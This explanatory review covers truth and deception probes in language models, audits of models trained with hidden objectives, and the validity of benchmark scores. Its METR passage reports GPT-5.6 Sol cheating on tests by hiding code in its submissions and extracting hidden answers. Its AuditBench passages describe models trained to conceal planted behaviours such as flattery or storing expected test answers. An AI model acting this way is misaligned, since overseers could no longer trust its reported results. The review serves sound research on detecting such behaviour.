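In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both kinds of probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true. The table gives the accuracy of the labelled probes on scientific facts.

| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts, with no negations in training | Negated facts, after training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies |
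|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

An accuracy of 37% is well below chance, so the probes were responding to something that goes with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones, rather than simply being confused by the new sentences. It might be how closely the main words are associated, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are with or without a "not" in the sentence. In the third column, the probes had trained on the original version of every fact and on 550 other negations, but they still did little better than chance.

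The unsupervised probes did no better. Their loss was low, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not". It gave statements without a negation an average output of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each group was true. Subtracting the averages should largely prevent this in a linear probe. The figures that Levinstein and Herrmann report come from a probe with an extra layer, which can pick up subtler traces of negation, but they say that the outcomes were similar across the methods they tried.

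Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more training data might correct the problem with "not", but they doubt that it can remove every confound. To label statements reliably, researchers must avoid disputed ones, such as the claim that Caesar invaded Gaul out of ambition. The true statements that remain are also uncontroversial, easy to verify and commonly believed, and a probe that tracked any of these properties would score well. It might even score better than a probe for truth, because some statements labeled true are doubtful, such as the statement that humans have five senses.

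Logical consistency does not remove the confound either. A probe might track whether a statement is both true and commonly believed. The probabilities that a statement has and lacks this combined property also add up to 1, as they would for any property.

### Evidence from generalisation and intervention

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made the tests harder to pass by accident. They wrote simple statements from fixed templates about which city is in which country, which number is larger and what Spanish words mean, together with negated or reversed versions. They also used a simpler probe, whose direction is the difference between two averages:

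*θ* = (average activations of true statements) − (average activations of false statements)

The formula helps explain why probes had trouble with negation. Suppose that one activation is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another is +2 when the city and country are closely associated and −2 when they are not. "Paris is in France" then gives (1, 2) and "Paris is in Japan" gives (−1, −2), so *θ* is (2, 4). The true statement "Paris is not in Japan" gives (1, −2) and scores 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6, so the probe classifies it as false. It also classifies "Paris is not in France" as true.

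If the training data include negated statements, the average for true statements becomes (1, 0) and the average for false ones becomes (−1, 0). The new *θ* is (2, 0), which is unaffected by the association because the negations break the link between truth and the confound. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other topics.

In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. The two topics seem to share little apart from truth or something close to it. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely text from unlikely text. The likelihood probes worked on some sets of statements but did worse than chance where true statements tended to be improbable, so the truth probes were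 not simply detecting probable text.

A probe that generalises well still shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label. While the model processed a false statement, they added *θ* to the relevant activations, which should make the rest of the network process the statement as true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled the false statement TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. For example, if the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE is normally −0.6 for false statements and +0.4 for true ones, and the intervention raises it to +0.25 for false statements, the effect is 0.85/1.0, or 0.85. They also tested the reverse by subtracting *θ* from the activations for true statements.

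The table shows the effects on statements about Spanish words in the 13-billion-weight model.

| Training statements | Logistic regression, false to true | Logistic regression, true to false | Difference of averages, false to true | Difference of averages, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

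In the first two rows, both types of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but moving the activations along one probe's direction had several times the effect of moving them along the other's. Two directions can therefore carry the same information while the model depends much more on one of them. The two types of probe differed less in the largest model.

The bottom row weakens the conclusion that the model uses truth itself. In one of the two experiments, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts changed the answers nearly as much. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so this experiment could not separate them well. Marks and Tegmark also concede that their simple statements cannot distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed. Their evidence rules out several simpler explanations of the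 probes' success, but not the one that most concerned Levinstein and Herrmann.

### The effect of surrounding text

Whether a sentence is true often depends on what came before it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested probes on pairs of sentences like "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". The first sentence supports the second, so it should raise the probe's output for the second. A contradicting sentence should lower that output, and an irrelevant one should not change it.

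A logistic regression probe for Llama2-7b, trained without any preceding sentences, assigned an average probability of 0.50 to answers to school science questions presented alone. This rose to 0.78 after supporting sentences and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones, as it should. But when Schouten and colleagues replaced those sentences with random characters, the probability moved about as much as it had with the real ones, and unrelated sentences had 0.9 times the effect. Training the probe on examples with relevant sentences roughly halved these errors.

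They also moved the first sentence's activations towards "false" and observed the probe's output for the second sentence. The output fell, by about ten percentage points at most, when the second sentence followed from the first, and rose when the first contradicted the second. This suggests that later processing makes some use of the truth direction. But they measured the effect with the same direction they had used to intervene, so it is weaker evidence of use than a change in the model's answers would be.

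### Decoding, using and believing

These experiments bear on three different claims: that someone can decode the truth of a statement from a model's activations, that the model uses this information to produce its output, and that the model believes the statement.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between the first two with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about whether a share price will rise or fall. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing everything the uncle says. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his opinions, because he buys shares based on what he himself expects. A probe's output may likewise depend entirely on the activations without corresponding to anything that guides the model.

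They use the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. High accuracy on new topics supports the first condition, and interventions support the second.

The third condition creates a problem for calibration. A model that has learned a common misconception should represent it as true, so a perfect probe for what the model takes to be true would sometimes disagree with the labels, which record the facts. If the probe outputs 0.95 for a false statement, either the probe is faulty or the model is mistaken, and the label cannot show which. Marks and Tegmark reduced the problem by using only statements that their models were very likely to get right, but nobody can observe a misrepresentation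 on those statements.

Some researchers think the third claim could never be true of a language model. Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together words without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a system that only predicts words does not make judgements, and contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopaedia does. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that an investor who cares only about profit may still need beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, predicting text may be easier for a system that keeps track of what is true.

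Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed one way this could happen. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to appear with true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts. After much more training, its activations separated true statements from false ones along a line, which improved its predictions. They found signs of the same pattern in ordinary language models.

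This answers the objection that training on prediction alone could not produce anything sensitive to truth, but it does not show that any particular model has beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann treat that as largely an empirical question, and suggest testing probes on statements about chance. For example, a model could read that an urn contains six yellow balls and four purple ones, followed by the statement that a ball drawn at random is purple. If the probe measures degrees of belief, its output should be close to 0.4. The results with random characters are some evidence against models having beliefs, or at least against the probes measuring them, since a meaningless string of letters would change few people's minds about whether children are wet.

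### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work explains part of the trouble with negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts at every layer of a model and tested each on the negated versions. It measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. In layers 4 to 10, probes that were almost perfect on ordinary facts had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, so they gave the false statement the higher score in nearly every pair. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way generalised well. A model may process the association between words before it processes the effect of "not" on the sentence, and probing only an early layer would miss the second step. However, Levinstein and Herrmann used very late layers, so probing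 too early does not explain their results.

Researchers disagree about how general the directions are. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of fact, but not between very different ones. Orgad and colleagues concluded that language models encode several notions of truthfulness. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles this with the earlier findings by arguing that some directions are general and others apply only to particular subjects. Its probes generalised well across most of the definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths it tested, but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The angle between two probes' directions, suitably adjusted, predicted almost perfectly how well one probe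 would do on the other's subject. The training that turns a language model into a chat assistant moved sycophantic lying further from the other kinds.

That failure matters because many people want probes to detect deception, and a false statement is not always deceptive. A model may repeat a misconception with no sign that it has better information, or it may mislead using only true statements. Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded dishonest expressions of opinion, such as "I like that plan", from their study. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains truth probes on simple facts like those of Azaria and Mitchell and tests them on ten collections of deceptive and honest responses from Google's Gemma 2 9B. In one comparison, it reports the result of the best probe for each collection. This shows what a well-chosen probe could achieve, but someone monitoring a new kind of deception would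 not have the labels needed to choose it.

Narrow training data explain many failures. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied the Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 27 billion weights. With standard training, probes seemed to do worse on larger models. When Kumar added examples in more writing styles, the average AUROC on styles absent from the training data was between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion model, and the apparent disadvantage of size disappeared. This supports the view that probes failed in earlier tests largely because of their training data. Adding styles does not help with confounds that no available label can separate from the target.

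A high AUROC can also coexist with many missed cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents working with software tools under pressure. For falsification, the AUROC was 0.979. The results depended heavily on how many false alarms were acceptable:

| Target | False-alarm rate on neutral turns | Share of deceptive runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2% | 56.8% |
| Falsification | 1% | 18.9% |
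| Falsification, concealment or equivocation | 2% | 35.9% |

The 56.8% is a share of whole runs and the 2% is a share of single turns, so dividing one by the other does not give a likelihood ratio. If one flagged turn were enough to flag a run, and the errors were independent, 33% of honest runs with 20 turns would be flagged at the 2% setting. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.7. At the 1% setting it would be close to 1.

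Google's Gemini produced the runs in this experiment, but the researchers replayed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The results show that GLM-4.7-Flash processes records of deceptive behaviour differently from records of other behaviour. This can give monitors a useful second opinion on the record, but it is not evidence about what Gemini took to be true when it acted.

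### Models with a planted behaviour

Statements labelled true or false serve as reference cases for truth. Researchers can create reference cases for what a model aims at or conceals by training a model to have a particular hidden objective. They can then test whether investigators who do not know the objective can find it.

For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way training scores its behaviour, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

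Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained each model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. The models then often confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train them further to stop confessing.

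The investigating agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically generated openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

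Tools that examine or change activations helped in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. In models trained on documents and with the milder method against confession, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. But two tools that only generated more varied prompts reached 15. Averaged over all the models, the best tools did not examine activations.

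The agent could also fail to draw the right conclusion after a tool revealed the right evidence. One group of models wrote programs that passed tests by storing the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

The scoring ignores false alarms, because the agent succeeds if just one of its ten guesses is right. An agent that never spoke to the model and always made the same ten guesses would succeed 43% of the time if those guesses covered six of the 14 behaviours. The tools can still be compared, since they were all scored the same way, but the 58% success rate doesn't measure how far an auditor should trust a report that a model has a hidden aim. A null test would give the agent models with nothing planted and count how often it reported something anyway. There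 is some reason to expect such false alarms, because models with activations shifted towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Planting a behaviour in a model does not guarantee that it is there. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models, with Qwen3-14B as the original model. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase over Qwen3-14B's rate had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. If the other six really lacked their intended behaviours, a perfect detector would appear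 to have a success rate of only 54%.

The paper's own method, which retrains a limited number of a model's weights, worked on all seven. This is encouraging but leaves the method's true success rate quite uncertain, because a method that works 65% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding seven times in a row.

### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to think that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, citing a finding by Minder and colleagues that training on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be spread more widely. The researchers also trained each model to show its planted behaviour while acting as a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and an objective that a model has in every role could look different in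 its activations.

The planted cases may be harder in another respect, because researchers trained these models specifically not to reveal their faults. A model with a natural fault may never have had such training and might reveal the fault when asked. Results from planted cases could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a method detects natural faults.

The differences among the planted models give some idea of its size. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and taught not to confess by the milder method, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and taught by the stricter method. In this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the results worse. Testing only the easier group would have led a researcher to badly overestimate the tools, even though both groups had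 the same 14 behaviours and started from the same model.

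## Benchmark scores as evidence of ability

How well the tools found planted behaviours depended on how researchers had built the models. A single model's score can also vary widely with the software that connects it to the test. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. To do well, a model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and finish it in few moves.

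### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the organisation that runs the benchmark, explains that the scores come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the task to a model and carries out the model's actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

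| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

Astra's two scores can both be right because they support different claims. Its 62.7% can be compared with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness, since both models had the same aids. The 99.9% shows how well Astra plays these games with the features OpenAI provides, which is closer to how customers use it. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is a mistake because the model and the harness both changed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison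 spread widely and that TNW's own coverage had repeated it.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much the harness affected scores. It reported that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize has since reported a similar effect with Astra.

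A low score in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The model may have failed because the harness did not preserve its reasoning. A near-perfect score is stronger evidence that a model has an ability, since preserving its reasoning does not give it the solution to a game. But the score covers only games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

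Even the human baseline depends on how it is defined. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, while OpenAI estimates from gameplay records that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both may be right, because one tester may solve a game that another cannot, and extra moves lower a player's score.

### One model with three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated on METR's software tasks. In one, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

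| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of the same length. It solves 6 honestly, fails 4 honestly and cheats on the other 10. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the researcher discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The tasks are longer than the model's 50% time horizon on the first calculation and within it on the other two.

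METR's standard method estimates that Sol can complete 11.3-hour tasks by permitted means about half the time. This may understate Sol's skill, since Sol might have honestly solved some of the tasks on which it took a shortcut. The estimate rises to over 270 hours if passing results count however Sol got them. That figure might interest someone worried about cheating, but finding a hidden answer takes a different skill from writing the program.

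Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. This helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Discarding those attempts would have been a fair way to estimate skill if Sol had cheated on a random selection of tasks.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions because of the review.

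### Three accounts of construct validity

Deciding which number to use requires knowing what the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists face this question whenever they test a construct, an attribute such as reasoning ability that nobody can observe directly. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes such a test valid.

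Suppose a researcher tests reasoning with number sequences, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, where the next number is 21. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a term such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of laws and correlations that connects it with other abilities and with observable tasks. For instance, good reasoners should also do well on logical syllogisms, and reasoning should correlate with working memory. On their account, the sequence test is valid to the extent that its scores fit this pattern.

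Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane used the word "valid" to describe interpretations and uses of scores. A high score might justify claiming that a model can continue number sequences, but not letting it check tax returns. Kane asks anyone making a claim to state each inference and assumption behind it and support them with evidence. Messick also treats the consequences of using a test as part of validity.

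Under Denny Borsboom's 2004 causal account, a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For example, a kitchen scale measures the weight of flour because differences in weight cause differences in the reading.

Freiesleben prefers the first account for language models. He objects that Borsboom's account leaves unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. A defender of Borsboom's account could look for the attribute inside the network, but researchers have so far mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing Paris. A defender could also conclude that nobody should attribute abilities to language models. Freiesleben thinks this goes too far, because talk of abilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

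He complains that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion about reasoning but say little about what reasoning is. He therefore recommends that researchers design a network before writing the benchmark. They could begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top.

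Borsboom doubts that a network can identify a single attribute, since few psychological terms can be identified unambiguously that way. Freiesleben answers that psychologists struggle to give the same people enough tests, whereas researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model. More benchmarks help only if they distinguish between the possible attributes. The truth probes had a similar problem, because no number of uncontroversial statements could distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed.

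It is also unclear whose network to use. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that nobody can transfer the whole Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to language models without distorting it. He describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 models into abilities from that theory and could not get an acceptable fit. As Duhem would have expected, this failure does not show whether the theory is inapplicable to language models or the benchmarks are poor tests of those abilities.

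Freiesleben concedes that the right network for language models may differ from the human one. His account still gives researchers something they can check now, and Borsboom's mostly does not. But a network that fits well would not show what produces the correlations, and Borsboom is right to ask for a cause.

### What the designers of benchmarks report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark designers deal with construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

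Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from readily available data, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model that does well on it may still fail when the numbers are larger.

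Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without such estimates or tests, readers can't tell whether a small difference in scores reflects a difference in ability. Suppose one model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 82%. If their errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

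The percentages in the review are approximate. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It mainly records what designers wrote, so a benchmark could be a good measure even if its designers never argued that it was.

### Whether tests of the same ability agree

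Researchers can also look for evidence of validity in the scores. Two benchmarks that measure reasoning should rank models in much the same order, which psychologists call convergent validity. Their rankings should agree less closely with those of a benchmark that measures something else, which is called discriminant validity.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen benchmarks covered abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered aspects of safety, such as bias and refusal. Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured, then calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models.

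The safety benchmarks often disagreed, and two tests of the same safety concept could rank the models quite differently. This does not prove that either test is bad, because their designers may mean different things by a word like "bias". Someone choosing a model would still need to know which meaning each test used.

Model rankings on two reasoning benchmarks were often no more similar than rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. A high score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular.

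In some cases, scores on benchmarks with a similar format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than scores on benchmarks for the same concept. Format is then a confound, because a model that is good at choosing from a list may do well on several tests for that reason alone.

Desai and colleagues also found individual benchmarks that seem mislabeled. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a set of questions designed to detect social bias, agreed more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model. If it mainly reflects reasoning, a company could raise the score by improving the model's reasoning without making the model less biased.

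In another test, Desai and colleagues asked whether two numbers per model would predict its answers on a pair of benchmarks better than one. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They hid 20% of the answers, fitted the one-number and two-number versions to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the hidden answers. If two numbers predict better, the benchmarks probably depend on different abilities.

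### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A score of 70% could come from a strong model on a hard test or a weak model on an easy one. Item response theory puts ability and difficulty on the same scale. In the form given by Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

*P*(correct) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

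Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The discrimination *a* determines how sharply the question separates models with ability just above *b* from models just below it. Probes use the same function σ to turn a weighted sum into a probability.

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 0.5. If *a* is 1, the probability is 0.73 for a model one unit above the difficulty and 0.27 for a model one unit below. If *a* is 2, these become 0.88 and 0.12. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so another version of the formula starts the curve at 0.25 instead of 0. With *a* equal to 1, this raises the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.45.

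Researchers don't know the abilities or difficulties in advance. They have a table showing which models answered which questions correctly, and look for the values of *θ*, *a* and *b* that make this table most probable. The data can't determine all of these values, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each *θ* − *b*, and therefore every probability, unchanged. Researchers therefore choose a zero point, for example by setting the average ability to 0. An ability of 1.3 then describes where a model stands among the models in the sample, not an absolute amount.

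Fitting the formula also assumes that a single ability explains all the answers. Suppose a test has equal numbers of algebra and geometry questions, all equally hard. One model gets 90% of the algebra and 10% of the geometry, and another does the reverse. Both score 50%, so the formula gives them the same ability and predicts a 50% chance of success on every question, which is badly wrong for both. Desai and colleagues warn that many benchmarks probably break this assumption. The usual fitting method also treats a model's answers as independent once its ability is known. Ten questions about one passage violate this, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong.

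A third assumption is that more of the attribute always helps. This is reasonable for arithmetic, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that it fails for tendencies such as caution. One of their questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless model takes the third option and a very cautious one takes the first, so both miss the second, which is the best choice. For such questions, the researchers replace the rising curve with one that rises and then falls.

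### Whether the common factor is only size

Researchers can use scores on many benchmarks to look for a few underlying abilities. A latent-factor model, which psychologists use for human test scores, treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden abilities plus an error:

score = *L*₁*f*₁ + *L*₂*f*₂ + … + error

The *f*s are a model's hidden abilities, and the *L*s, called loadings, measure how much the benchmark depends on each ability. Ilić and Gignac used this method and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. They called it "artificial general ability", by analogy with general intelligence in people.

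Kearns suspects that such factors mostly reflect model size. Larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, a pattern that computer scientists describe with scaling laws. Scores on algebra and geography could rise together because some models are a hundred times larger than others, even if the two tests had nothing else in common. People do not vary in this way, so psychologists have no reason to include size in their formula.

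Kearns also criticises a method from computer science. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores of 77 models on several benchmarks to three numbers per model, chosen to preserve as much variation as possible, and used them to predict performance on other tasks. Kearns objects that this method does not account for measurement error. If a model loses marks on one benchmark because its instructions are confusing, the method treats the loss as a lack of ability.

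His own model combines the two approaches. Size affects the hidden abilities, and the abilities affect the scores, with room for error:

ability = *w* × log(size) + a part that size does not explain

adjusted score = *L*₁ × ability₁ + *L*₂ × ability₂ + … + error

Size here means the number of weights in a model. Kearns adjusts the scores so that their relation to ability follows an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory, because a score cannot rise above 100% or, on average, fall below the level of guessing. He fitted his statistical model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of puzzles, including detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

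An ordinary latent-factor model gave one large factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the single factor was an illusion produced by size.

His own results do not quite support this. Another version, which used the S-shaped curve but left out size, gave shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the large factor. A factor can also correlate with size and still be an ability, just as children's vocabulary grows with age but is not the same thing as age. Size explained only 47% of the variation in the large factor, and larger models might simply have more general ability.

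The comparisons of fit are mixed too. Including size improved two standard measures that balance accuracy against complexity, but slightly worsened measures of how closely the model matched the data.

Kearns then tested how well each method could predict scores on a set of puzzles it had not seen. He used the lowest 80% of those scores to learn how they related to the abilities, then predicted the highest 20%.

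| Method | Average squared error on the held-out scores |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.473 |
| Kearns's combined model | 1.156 |

Both methods that use other scores did much better than size alone, which suggests that they capture something besides size. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Kearns's model did better on 12 of the 19 sets, and a fair coin flipped 19 times lands heads at least 12 times about 18% of the time. About 70% of the model's advantage came from one set of puzzles about the timing of events.

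The sample of 4,395 models may also provide less independent evidence than its size suggests, because many of the models could be slight variations on each other. Kearns removed only models with missing results. Ilić and Gignac reduced a set of 3,862 models from an earlier version of the same leaderboard to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

### Memorised questions and wrong answers

Statistical methods cannot make a score good evidence of ability if the model was trained on the answers. The internet text that developers use for training may include questions from a public benchmark, a problem called contamination.

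Suppose a model can solve 70% of a certain kind of problem but has memorised the answers to a random 40% of the benchmark. It gets all the memorised questions right and 70% of the others, so it scores 82%. On new problems of the same difficulty, its score will drop to 70%. Asking the old questions again would not reveal the contamination, because the error is systematic.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a well-known set of math word problems for schoolchildren, to show how to apply their recommendations. They approve of much of its design. Its makers wrote the problems from scratch, had people check the dataset for reliability before release, and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not hide its reasoning. But the makers did not keep a set of problems secret or include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their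 training data and remove it.

Other researchers later wrote similar problems and found that models scored significantly lower on them. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason, but the new problems could also be harder. The comparison is convincing only if the two sets are equally difficult, which researchers could check by giving both to people who had seen neither. A significant drop doesn't necessarily mean that models learned nothing, since the model in the example above could still solve most of the new problems.

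Contamination can also happen more slowly, without any model seeing the questions. If developers keep whichever training methods raise the GSM8K score, they will gradually select methods that suit GSM8K. Testing on secret problems in exactly the same style might not reveal this, because the methods would suit those problems too.

Some benchmarks also have wrong official answers. If 50 out of 1,000 are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score 95%. A model that scores 98% must have given at least 30 wrong answers that match the official ones. It may have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers, or it may have memorised their answers. An odd wrong answer, such as 417 where the correct one is 36, is much better evidence of memorisation than a mistake anyone might make. Correcting the official answers makes the score more accurate, but researchers can keep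 the old answers to look for contamination.

Item response theory can help find faulty questions. If strong models get a question wrong more often than weak ones, its discrimination *a* comes out negative, which is a reason to check the official answer. A mistake that affects every model equally only makes the question look difficult.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about using it to support claims about logical reasoning as a whole. Even with no contamination or mistakes in the benchmark, its scores would be weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general than of grade-school mathematics.

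### Sound results that do not combine
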